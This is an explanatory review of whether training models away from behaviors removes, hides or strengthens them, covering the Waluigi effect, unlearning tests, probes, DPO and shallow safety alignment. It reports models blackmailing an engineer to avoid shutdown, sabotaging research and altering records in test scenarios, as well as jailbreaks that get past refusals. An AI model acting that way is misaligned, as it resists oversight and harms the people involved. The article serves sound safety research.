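# Does Training a Model Away from a Behavior Make It Easier to Elicit?

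## What "easier to elicit" can mean

Developers train AI models to stop doing some things as well as to do others. Chatbots learn to refuse dangerous requests, language models go through training meant to make them forget particular books, and image generators lose, or seem to lose, the ability to draw in a living artist's style. These are examples of suppression, which is any training or instruction meant to stop a model (or a person) from producing something. Elicitation is getting a model to show a behavior by prompting it, training it further or changing its internal activity. Researchers disagree about whether suppression removes a behavior, only hides it, or makes it easier to elicit than it would have been otherwise.

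A case from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, shows why a test score does not settle the matter. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the obvious remedy, which was to generate scenarios similar to the tests and train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of that data it fell to about 1%.

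Training a model on scenarios that resemble a blackmail test can nearly eliminate blackmail in that test without preventing misconduct in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, scored near zero on blackmail but still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on the test-like scenarios did not lower misconduct in separate automated audits. In follow-up work, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

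The evidence does not show that the training pushed the bad behavior somewhere else. Failing to lower misconduct is different from raising it, and later Claude models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many ways besides their anti-blackmail training. To show that this training made matters worse, one would need to run the same audits on a copy of Sonnet 4.5 trained without it.

### Training a behavior away and bringing it back

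A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The pretrained model can continue many kinds of text, including unwanted kinds. Developers then adjust the weights in smaller rounds of training, called fine-tuning. The simplest way to suppress a behavior during fine-tuning is to train the model on examples of the right reply. In refusal training, each example pairs a request with an answer that declines it, and each training step makes the refusal a little more probable.

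Reward training doesn't require an example of a good reply. The model writes its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-graded replies more probable and low-graded ones less so. The scoring system is often a second model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. This method can only make a behavior less likely if the model produces it during training, and it works only as well as the grader distinguishes good conduct from bad. Kutasov and colleagues used such a preference model to pick their training transcripts and got worse results than the drop to 15%. They attribute this to the preference model's poor judgment of proper behavior in those scenarios.

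Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge without retraining it from scratch. The developer supplies a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, the data on which performance should hold up. One common objective, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, put to the test, is

Loss = −Loss(forget) + α × Loss(retain)

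Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ordinary training lowers it. The minus sign reverses this for the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting it, while α sets how strongly training protects everything else. Deeb and Roger also tested a method that disturbs the model's internal activity on the forget set and holds it steady elsewhere, and another that trains the model on wrong answers. None of these objectives measures whether the knowledge is gone, because a model can satisfy all of them either by losing the knowledge or by no longer expressing it.

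Elicitation works through the same few channels. A prompt changes only the input. Further fine-tuning changes the weights again, which creates a difficulty for the whole subject, because enough fine-tuning can teach a behavior to a model that never had it. A third method, steering, leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. Researchers add a fixed pattern v to the model's internal activity h while the model runs:

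h′ = h + βv

Here β sets the strength. One popular way to find v is to take the average activity over examples of a behavior and subtract the average over examples without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of work, reports that steering reliably changes how often a model refuses, although a pattern that works for one model or task may fail on another.

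### What a probe establishes

Claims that a model has "hidden" behavior usually rest on measurements of its internal activity, h. A representation is the pattern of this activity that encodes a concept, and a probe is a simple classifier that tests whether the concept can be read from it. A probe usually computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where ŷ is its guess about the concept and g converts a raw score into that guess. Researchers fit W and b on labeled examples, then measure how often the probe is right on new ones. A model can carry information that plays no part in its output, so a probe that finds a concept the model declines to talk about does not show that the behavior is still intact.

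*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed this on BERT, an early language model. A probe on BERT's last layer could correctly tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When the researchers removed everything that let such a probe work, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe could read grammatical category (noun, verb and finer divisions) about as well, at 90%, but removing that information cut word prediction from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%. Word prediction depended heavily on the grammatical information in that layer and not on the phrase information, a difference that could not be inferred from the probe scores. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the phrase information in an earlier layer.

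The gap persists in newer models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements deceptively, split its internal activity into thousands of small components and removed some of them. Removing components that only the probe relied on changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing those that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed, and removing random ones changed 1%.

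Probes can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that probes score poorly after the kind of unlearning that disturbs a model's internal activity, even though prompts can still draw out the knowledge. Similarly, if removing information from a model changes nothing, that doesn't prove the model wasn't using it, because Barez and colleagues note that the model may hold the same information in a second form. A probe result is therefore a reason to look for a hidden behavior, but confirming the behavior requires observing what the model does.

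### Removal, savings and rebound

To claim that training removed a behavior is to claim that the model is now like one that never learned it (the clean comparison model). *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) sets a strict standard for this. Unlearning succeeds only if the result is indistinguishable from a model trained on the same data without any examples of the behavior. Cancelling the influence of only the forget set, the particular examples chosen for removal, is called untraining, and it may have no visible effect. For instance, a model trained on many circles will still recognize circles after the influence of two of them is removed. The distinction matters for a behavior like blackmail because a developer only ever has a sample of it to train against.

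Deeb and Roger propose a test for whether a model has unlearned a single fact, such as the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the organization had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights of a model that had perfectly unlearned the date should not differ in any predictable way. Deeb and Roger write this condition as I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the true answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another.

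Nobody can compute that for a real model, so researchers test its behavior instead. But a model's failure to show a behavior is only weak evidence that the underlying ability is gone. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved a model's weights along a straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. Along that line, word-for-word recall of the target text dropped before knowledge of its content did.

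A clean model can also score above zero. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen a set of made-up birthdays, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions peaked at 31.2%, so a suppressed model that reached 31% after the same training would have shown no sign of remembering anything. Deeb and Roger criticize earlier relearning tests for lacking a reliable baseline of this kind, because the number of training steps alone can't distinguish hidden knowledge from knowledge the test has just taught.

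Savings measure how much faster a suppressed model regains a behavior than a clean comparison model learns it. They are the natural measure for the claim that suppression leaves a behavior in place. The idea comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who observed that people relearn seemingly forgotten material faster than they first learned it. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found that speech-recognition models that had switched from one language to another relearned the lost language 14% faster than models with no exposure to it learned it.

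Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made a tighter comparison using invented facts in a small language model. One version of the model learned a fact, while a matched version saw the same names and possible answers but never the link between them. Both then trained on about 3,000 other facts, until the first version had partly forgotten the original fact. When relearning began, that version improved faster, even after subtracting each version's starting level. Relearning also took about 18% fewer updates than learning a fact the model had never seen. Neither study involved suppression, so savings can appear after ordinary forgetting. Finding them after suppression therefore shows that traces survived, but not whether the suppression strengthened them.

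Rebound means that the same elicitation produces more of the behavior after suppression than it would have without suppression. This would show that training the behavior away had made it easier to elicit. The baseline has to be the unsuppressed model given the same prompts or the same further training, because the elicitation may increase the behavior in any model. Deeb and Roger measure recovery against this baseline by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so only a ratio above 1 would count as rebound.

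The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told language models not to mention a concept and then probed for it. The concept was far more readable than when the prompt left it out, which makes the ban look like a mistake. It was generally less readable than when the prompt asked for it, which makes the ban look like a partial success. Rebound would require the forbidden concept to come out above the requested one, and overall it did not. (This was a test of instructions, with the weights untouched, and of readability more than of behavior.)

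### A worked example

Suppose a model shows an unwanted behavior in 80% of trials, and training against the behavior cuts that to 4% (all numbers here are invented). Researchers then train the model for 50 more steps designed to bring the behavior back. They give the same 50 steps to a copy that was never trained against the behavior and to a clean comparison model.

| Model | Before the 50 steps | After the 50 steps |
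|---|---|---|
| Unsuppressed | 80% | 85% |
| Suppressed | 4% | 76% |
| Clean comparison | 0% | 12% |

Suppression removed 76 points (80 − 4), and the further training restored 72 of them (76 − 4), a share of 72/76, or about 95%. A developer can use this share, which takes the model before suppression as its baseline, to judge how little suppression protected against this elicitation. It does not show where the 72 points came from, since some of them might be new learning.

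The clean model reached 12% after the same 50 steps, so the savings are 76 − 12 = 64 points. Subtracting each model's starting level first, as Zhou does, gives 72 − 12 = 60. Either way, the model did not learn most of the returning behavior in those 50 steps, which rules out removal.

There is still no rebound, because 76% is below 85%. The behavior is easy to elicit from the suppressed model in the sense that 50 steps raised it from 4% to 76%, but the unsuppressed model shows more of it after the same treatment. A developer who saw only the suppressed model's rise might conclude that suppression had made the behavior easier to elicit. Comparing the two models' gains could suggest the same thing, since the suppressed model rose by 72 points and the unsuppressed one, which started near the top, by only 5. Comparing the suppressed model with its own rate before suppression could also mislead,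 because a final rate of 82% would exceed its original 80% and still fall short of 85%. With 100 trials per model, the nine-point gap has a standard error of between five and six points, so these results can't rule out a small rebound with much confidence.

The main views of suppression differ on what that 76 should be. If suppression strengthens the behavior, the figure should be above 85. One possible reason, known as the Waluigi argument, is that training a model toward one trait also sharpens its representation of the opposite trait. If suppression hides the behavior, the figure should be close to 85 and far above 12. The usual evidence for this view is that unlearned knowledge often returns quickly. If suppression can remove the behavior, some training method should bring the figure down to about 12.

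## The view that training against a trait strengthens its opposite

The best-known argument that suppressing a behavior makes it easier to elicit is the Waluigi effect, which Cleo Nardo described in an essay in early 2023. It is named after Waluigi, the spiteful double of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo claims that once developers have trained a language model to have a desirable property, users can more easily get it to show the exact opposite. For instance, a chatbot trained to be polite would be easier to make rude.

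### A model as a mixture of characters

The argument starts from the fact that the right continuation of a text depends on who is speaking. A few lines of dialogue rarely settle that, so in Nardo's picture the model's prediction is a weighted average over all the characters who might have produced the text so far:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(next word | character, text)

As the text grows, the weights, P(character | text), shift toward characters who would probably have said what it contains. Prompting and training are then two ways of moving weight toward the character a developer wants.

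Nardo's example is a chatbot, Bob, whose prompt contains a short dialogue in which someone tells Bob that he hates croissants and Bob heartily agrees. Someone reading this on the first page of a novel might believe Bob, or might suspect that he lives under a tyranny that controls what people eat and that he secretly likes croissants. A model that has learned from novels would give some weight to both versions of Bob. Since both would say the same things at this point in the story, more dialogue of this kind does little to help the model tell them apart.

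### Why the opposite would be close at hand

One reason to expect the second Bob is that rules tend to appear in text near cases of people breaking them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that members have been discussing pink elephants, and a law against motorcycle gangs suggests that the country has some. A model could learn this association in general form and treat any rule in its prompt as a sign that someone is about to break it. (Whether training documents that deny a claim end up teaching it is a related question.)

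Nardo's second reason concerns information. Suppose a character is a list of traits with a score for each, such as polite (+0.8), smart (+0.3) and deceitful (−0.2). Nearly all the information needed to specify the character goes into defining the traits, and reversing a score takes about one more bit. Nardo writes this as

K(opposite | character) ≪ K(opposite)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Nardo suspects that −log₂ P(X) is a better measure for a language model, where P(X) is the probability the model gives to character X. On that measure a character with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten bits. Either way, once developers have done the expensive work of picking out a detailed character, a user only has to flip the signs.

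This view is more convincing for unusual characters than for ordinary ones. A pretrained model already has the concepts "kind" and "unkind", so a user can ask for unkindness directly, and training the model to be kind gives that user no shortcut. Training could create a shortcut to the opposite of a character that pretraining did not supply, such as the particular manner a company designs for its assistant. But it is often unclear which of a character's traits to reverse. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist, and a chatbot that answers every question with the word "plant" has no obvious opposite.

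The third reason is that opposites and reversals are common in stories. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and want a family, so a reader who has met them can predict the arrival of a rich woman who hates dogs and wants their fur. Trusted friends in fiction also often prove to be traitors. But villains reform too, as Dickens's Scrooge does, and most conversations outside fiction contain neither kind of reversal. Critics of the argument add that developers could train a model on many conversations in which an assistant stays helpful throughout. The model might then learn that assistants do not behave like characters in novels.

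### From prompts to training

All three reasons apply most directly to prompts, while the claim is about training. They bear on training because reward training grades only what a model writes. A secretly rude character who behaves well whenever a grader is watching earns the same grades as a sincerely polite one, so the grades don't favor the sincere one. Training removes openly rude characters, and their weight passes to those that remain, including the pretenders.

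Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model starts with 60% of its weight on openly rude characters, 35% on sincerely polite ones and 5% on rude ones who pretend to be polite. If training removes the openly rude characters and leaves the rest in proportion, the pretenders' share rises from 5% to 12.5% (5/40). In that sense, training has strengthened the hidden opposite of politeness. But the total share of rude characters, open and secret, has fallen from 65% to 12.5%.

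No prompt could produce rebound in this example, as long as openly rude characters are at least as rude as pretenders. However a prompt changes the weights, the untrained model has the same ratio of pretenders to sincere characters as the trained one, and it also has openly rude characters. Training could make rudeness easier to elicit only by raising that ratio, which it doesn't do here because pretenders and sincere characters get the same grades.

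Training would make a pretender that sometimes slips less likely, because the grader would penalize the slips. Defenders of the argument reply that the remaining pretenders will be those that never slip, because the trigger for their behavior did not come up in training. That is possible, but it describes a behavior that training failed to reach, which is closer to the view that suppression hides a behavior than to the view that it strengthens one.

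### Whether a switch is permanent

Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot is likely to switch to the bad character during a long conversation, and that the switch is permanent. A sincerely polite character never says anything rude, so a single rude remark reduces that character's weight to zero. No polite remark can rule out the bad character, because a character that is pretending to be polite makes polite remarks all the time. Nardo inferred that any conversation that goes on long enough will end with the chatbot playing the bad character.

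The asymmetry is real, but the inference fails. Suppose the model begins with 5% of its weight on the bad character, who has a 10% chance of showing itself in each reply. The chance that it has appeared within n replies is

0.05 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which comes to about 4.4% after 20 replies. It can never exceed 5%, because in the other 95% of conversations there is no bad character to appear. Meanwhile, every clean reply is weak evidence that the character is good. After n clean replies the weight on the bad character is

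0.05 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9ⁿ)

| Replies | Chance of a switch so far | Weight on the bad character if all replies were clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 4.97% | 0.03% |

Critics raised this objection soon after the essay appeared, and Nardo conceded that a switch is not inevitable. The best defense of the original conclusion is that models have limited memory. If a model can take only the last ten replies into account, its weight on the bad character never falls below 1.8%, which leaves a 0.18% chance of a switch at every reply. The chance that a switch has happened then passes 50% after about 376 replies. With a memory of 50 replies, that takes about 24,000 replies. Even with limited memory, then, a switch becomes likely only in conversations many times longer than the model can read at once.

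A switch to the bad character is also less permanent if that character misbehaves only occasionally, because a lasting switch requires it to keep misbehaving after the first time. If it misbehaves in only 10% of replies, there is a 35% chance that ten clean replies will follow its first rude remark. The remark is then no longer in the memory of a model that retains only the last ten replies.

The whole calculation depends on the 5% starting weight, and the argument about permanence does not show how training changes that weight. If training cut it to 1%, the chance of a switch could never exceed 1% in a model with full memory. The bad character would also be harder to elicit deliberately. A prompt 50 times more likely to occur in text about the bad character would raise a starting weight of 5% to 72%, but would raise 1% to only 34%.

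### A formal model of the effect

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, set out to show mathematically that strengthening a good character strengthens its opposite. They treat a model's output distribution P as a product of components:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here o is a possible output, the weights β add up to one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Every component affects every output, to a degree set by its weight, whereas in Nardo's mixture a single character produces each text and the model assigns probabilities to which character it is.

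Each component has a profile, vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − E[log Pᵢ], which measures how much it favors each output compared with its average under P. Two components are opposed if their profiles are negatively correlated, so one tends to favor what the other disfavors. Small changes Δβᵢ in the weights shift log P(o) by approximately Σ Δβᵢ vᵢ(o).

Now suppose training raises the weight of a good component, H, by δ, while the model's overall outputs move by no more than ε. On its own, the added weight would move the outputs by δ‖v_H‖, where ‖v_H‖ is the size of the good component's profile. If that is more than ε, something has to cancel the excess. Leaving out an error term that becomes negligible for small changes, Lee and colleagues prove that

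G ≥ δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖ − C

G adds up the weight gained by opposed components, multiplying each gain by the strength of the opposition. C does the same for the weight lost by components that resemble the good one.

For example, suppose ‖v_H‖ = 1, δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.04, so that 0.06 must be cancelled. Training could do this by strengthening an opposed component. If that component's profile is the reverse of the good one at half the strength, it must gain 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 in weight, taken from a component that is neutral among outputs. But training could also remove 0.10 in weight from a milder version of the good character, with a profile 60% as strong. This cancels 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 without the opposed component gaining any weight.

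The theorem therefore does not make a stronger Waluigi unavoidable. Lee and colleagues also describe a simpler case, in which there is one opposed component and none of the others loses weight, and conclude that the opposed component must gain weight whenever ε is small enough. This cannot happen, because the weights must add up to one. If the good component gains weight and none of the remaining components loses any, the opposed component must lose weight.

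Real training only partly meets the assumptions. Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point, and Lee and colleagues show that, for small changes, such a penalty amounts to a cap on ε. But a cap on movement does not force training to add more good weight than the cap allows and then cancel the surplus. If δ were 0.04 in the example above, the good component would reach the cap by itself, and training would not need to cancel anything.

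The proof also covers only hidden weights, not whether a prompt could bring out the opposed component. Lee and colleagues note that their components need not match any persona or circuit that a researcher could find in a trained model. They also prove that any output distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of distinct components. Whether a given model "contains" an opposed component that gained weight can therefore depend on how one splits its output distribution.

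They suggest bringing the bad character out on purpose and then training against it. They prove that, for the same allowed movement, this reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing the good character alone if the bad character adds a direction of change that was not available before and that affects those outcomes. The comparison does not count the movement needed to bring the bad character out, and the paper includes no experiment on a language model.

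### The evidence from chatbots

Nardo's main real-world example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 turned rude or hostile in several published conversations and did not seem to become polite again. Critics answered that poor fine-tuning could explain this without any Waluigi effect. Some suspected that Bing Chat had received less preference training than ChatGPT. If so, too much preference training would be an unlikely explanation for its behavior.

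Meanwhile, ChatGPT was becoming harder to switch into a bad character. One critic got it to give a single forbidden answer, but it then went back to refusing. A defender of the theory asked how anyone could know that the refusals came from the good character and not from a bad one that was pretending again. But if any good behavior might be a pretense, no behavior can count as evidence against the theory.

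Nardo also treated the success of jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules) as support for this view. But a successful jailbreak shows only that the behavior can still be elicited after training, unless someone also tries the same prompt on the model without that training. Comparing older chatbots with newer ones doesn't isolate the effect of training against the behavior, since more capable models are also better at following strange prompts.

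Another objection is that preference training may only change how a model uses what it already knows. A model probably learns most of what it knows about rudeness in pretraining, which involves far more steps than fine-tuning. Preference training then favors the more polite of two replies, so no step rewards the ruder one. Training might sharpen the notion of unfriendliness that a model needs in order to avoid it, but as the probes on BERT showed, a clearer representation of a trait need not mean a stronger tendency to show it.

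Nardo did cite one comparison of roughly the right kind. Perez and colleagues found that models' expressed wish not to be shut down, along with several other worrying traits, generally increased with the amount of preference training and with model size. This is a reason to worry about side effects, but it is weaker evidence for the Waluigi effect, because wanting to avoid shutdown is not clearly the opposite of anything the training rewarded.

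### A forbidden word in Llama-2

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked inside Meta's Llama-2 chat models for parts that work against an instruction. They asked the models to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade them to use the correct answer. The models often gave a wrong answer. The researchers divided the network into more than 1,000 components and ranked them by how much each helped to suppress the forbidden word.

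About 35 components were enough to reproduce the suppression reliably. Wang and colleagues describe them as fairly varied, with many relying on faulty rules of thumb. The researchers exploited one of these rules to make the suppression fail. This suggests that suppression can be fragile, but even fragile suppression may leave the forbidden word less likely than it would be without any.

A member of the project later reported that some other components did the reverse, consistently making the forbidden word more likely when the prompt forbade it. The project called them "Waluigi components", and the finding resembles the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of why trying not to think of something can backfire. A researcher who had studied similar components elsewhere suggested that they simply keep the model from being overconfident. For example, they might raise a forbidden word's probability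 from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 without ever making it a likely answer.

The experiment also tested a prompt instruction on models that had already been through chat training, so it could not show whether that training had created the opposing components or whether they came from pretraining.

### A direct test

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that directly compares base and trained models for the Waluigi effect, though one may exist. One of the early critics had outlined such a test, in which researchers register predictions in advance and then compare base models with their fine-tuned versions without knowing which is which. The researchers would have to define the opposite of the trained property beforehand, because a character such as a preacher has many possible opposites. They would then give both models the same prompts and check whether the trained one showed the opposite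 more often.

The main complication is that fine-tuning usually makes a model better at following all kinds of instructions, including instructions to play a villain. A fair test would also ask both models to play an unrelated character that is about as hard to play. If the trained model improved equally at both characters, general skill would explain the result, but a larger gain for the opposite character would support Nardo's view.

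Such a test could also help separate Nardo's reasons. If a trait's opposite is easy to elicit because specifying it takes little extra information, the effect should appear even in a model whose training text contains hardly any fiction. If the effect comes from stories about traitors and rebels, it should be smaller in that model, and shrink further with training on many conversations in which the assistant never turns into its opposite.

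## The view that training hides a behavior and leaves it in place

Many researchers think that refusal training and reward training based on human preferences leave in place most of what a model learned in pretraining. On this view, the training adds a mechanism that redirects the model's output, and the old behavior returns when that mechanism fails.

### Why a small change is enough

The case for this view starts from the fact that training changes a model less as the model gets better at matching its training examples. When developers train a model on example refusals, the loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the word in the example. This loss pushes the word's score up in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.8 when p is 20% and 0.01 when p is 99%. Once the model is nearly certain to produce the refusals, further training on them barely changes the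 weights, even if the weights still encode the old behavior.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training that works without a separate grader, fades in the same way. Each training example pairs a good reply with a bad one, and the loss is

Loss = −log σ(z), where z = β × [log(P(good)/P₀(good)) − log(P(bad)/P₀(bad))]

P is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, P₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The push is proportional to 1 − σ(z), which falls from 0.5 at the start, when z = 0, to about 0.02 when z reaches 4.

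DPO directly lowers the probability of the bad reply. But, as with the unlearning objectives, hiding the behavior would be enough to nearly stop training. Finding out whether training does hide it requires looking inside trained models.

### Toxic text in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for an answer in GPT-2 medium, a small early language model from OpenAI. Much of the computation in such a model happens in units called neurons. Together, the neurons of one layer add the following to the model's internal activity:

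Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the layer's input. Each neuron has a fixed output pattern, vᵢ, and a second set of weights, kᵢ, that determines how strongly it responds to x. The function f keeps the response, mᵢ, near zero unless kᵢ · x is large enough.

Some of these output patterns make insults and swear words more probable. Lee, Bai and colleagues picked the 128 patterns most similar to a toxicity probe. Subtracting one of them from the model's activity lowered the average toxicity of its replies to provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then trained the original model with DPO on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208.

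The training hardly changed the toxic patterns. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Small changes spread across the layers altered x, so that the toxic neurons responded less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron responds only when k · x is above zero, and that a certain prompt makes k · x equal 0.3. If twenty earlier components each change x enough to lower k · x by 0.02, it drops to −0.1 and the neuron stops responding, although its own weights haven't changed. Lee, Bai and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic ability without removing it, and they could bring the toxic text back by reactivating the neurons.

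In a later study of four models, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) disputed how much these neurons explain. They copied the toxic neurons' activity from the trained model into the untrained one. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons, this should have lowered toxicity about as much as full training did. In GPT-2, full training lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210 (on a different scoring tool), while the copied activity lowered it only to 0.465, about 24% of the drop. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the copied activity accounted for about 3% of the drop.

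DPO shifted almost every neuron a little. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after training and the rest contributed more, but the reductions outweighed the increases. Copying the activity of all the neurons whose contribution fell reproduced at least 85% of the training's effect in each of the four models.

Both studies found that the weights had barely moved, so their disagreement is about where the redirection sits. If it is spread over thousands of neurons, it may be harder to undo at any single point. The small size of the change is weaker evidence than it seems that the ability survived, because small changes can have large effects. In GPT-2, a change that left the weights more than 99% similar cut toxicity by more than half, and a change that small could in principle damage an ability badly. Lee, Bai and colleagues provided better evidence by getting the toxic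 text back in one small model.

### A wrapper around old abilities

It is hard to know exactly what an ordinary language model could do before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by building toy models with known abilities. One ability was to count how often a certain letter occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count a different letter, sometimes using strings in which the new letter always occurred a fixed number of times, q, more often than the old one. A model could get all of these answers right by counting the old letter and adding a constant:

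new answer = g(f(x)) = f(x) + q

Here f is the old ability and g, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, is a small addition to it. Fine-tuned models often learned wrappers, which often occupied only a few weights or neurons. Removing those weights or neurons restored the old counting, and a probe could still recover the old count from models that no longer gave it as their answer. Experiments with models trained on simple children's stories supported the same conclusion.

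The counting task favored keeping the models' old ability, because the new answer was computed from the old count. Refusal doesn't depend on the old ability in this way, since a model can decline to explain how to pick a lock without working out how to do it. If its knowledge of locks survives refusal training, that is because nothing in the training removes it, and heavier training might. Jain and colleagues considered only fine-tuning with small steps. They also counted a capability as present if a simple readout could recover its result from any layer, which is a weaker standard than requiring the model to be able to act on that result.

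Real chat models keep some information that they refuse to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked models questions they often refuse, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation, and recorded the number each model gave when its refusal failed. They then had each model read a neutral sentence naming the occupation, and trained probes to predict that number from the model's internal activity. For a chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between prediction and answer was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. The correlations were lower for two smaller models.

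Probes trained on the pretrained models sometimes worked on the chat versions too, so fine-tuning had left at least some of this information in the same form. These probes often failed for political figures and invented names. When Shrivastava and Holtzman made the models compare two items, the models' choices tended to match the probes' predictions. This suggests that the models use the information, although the researchers had to get past refusals to get these comparisons too.

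### Safety in the first few words

A redirection can also be shallow, affecting only the beginning of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which produced harmful replies 68.6% and 85.4% of the time. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, a sentence that starts as a refusal usually ends as one, so a pretrained model can finish a refusal without any safety training.

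This means that training can make a model look safe just by making such openings likely. The chat version of Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions. To find out whether training had changed anything further on, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful replies and compared what the chat and pretrained models predicted at each point. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The difference between two sets of predictions for the next token is the KL divergence,

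D = Σ P_chat(t) × log(P_chat(t) / P_pretrained(t))

where the sum runs over every possible next token t, and D is zero if the models agree completely. The divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later in the reply. Once a reply had got past its opening without a refusal, the chat models often went on to produce harmful text.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, and hardly anyone would write a reply that starts to help with a crime and then declines. Reward training has a similar gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful continuation for the grader to penalize. The researchers could extend the effect further into the reply by training on artificial examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

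More recent work confirms that the depth depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training examples in stages. Over a whole reply, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Shallow safety is therefore a common but avoidable result of training.

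### Whether refusal training teaches the forbidden concept

To refuse selectively, a model has to distinguish the requests it should refuse from the rest. If refusal training taught it this distinction, the training would give it a clearer representation of what it is supposed to avoid, which is part of the Waluigi argument. But the model might already have learned the distinction in pretraining.

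Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes on four pretrained models and their chat versions. The probes had to separate 200 unsafe prompts from 250 safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Tsatsos scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

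| Model | AUC, pretrained | AUC, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.948 |

A classifier given only the text of the prompts reached 0.728, so the pretrained models had learned something about harm that word or letter counts don't capture. The chat versions did slightly better than the pretrained ones. Refusal training may have improved their recognition of harm, but chat models also go through many other kinds of training that could explain the gain. The probes also responded partly to how dangerous a prompt sounded. On a second set of prompts, probes trained on the pretrained models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

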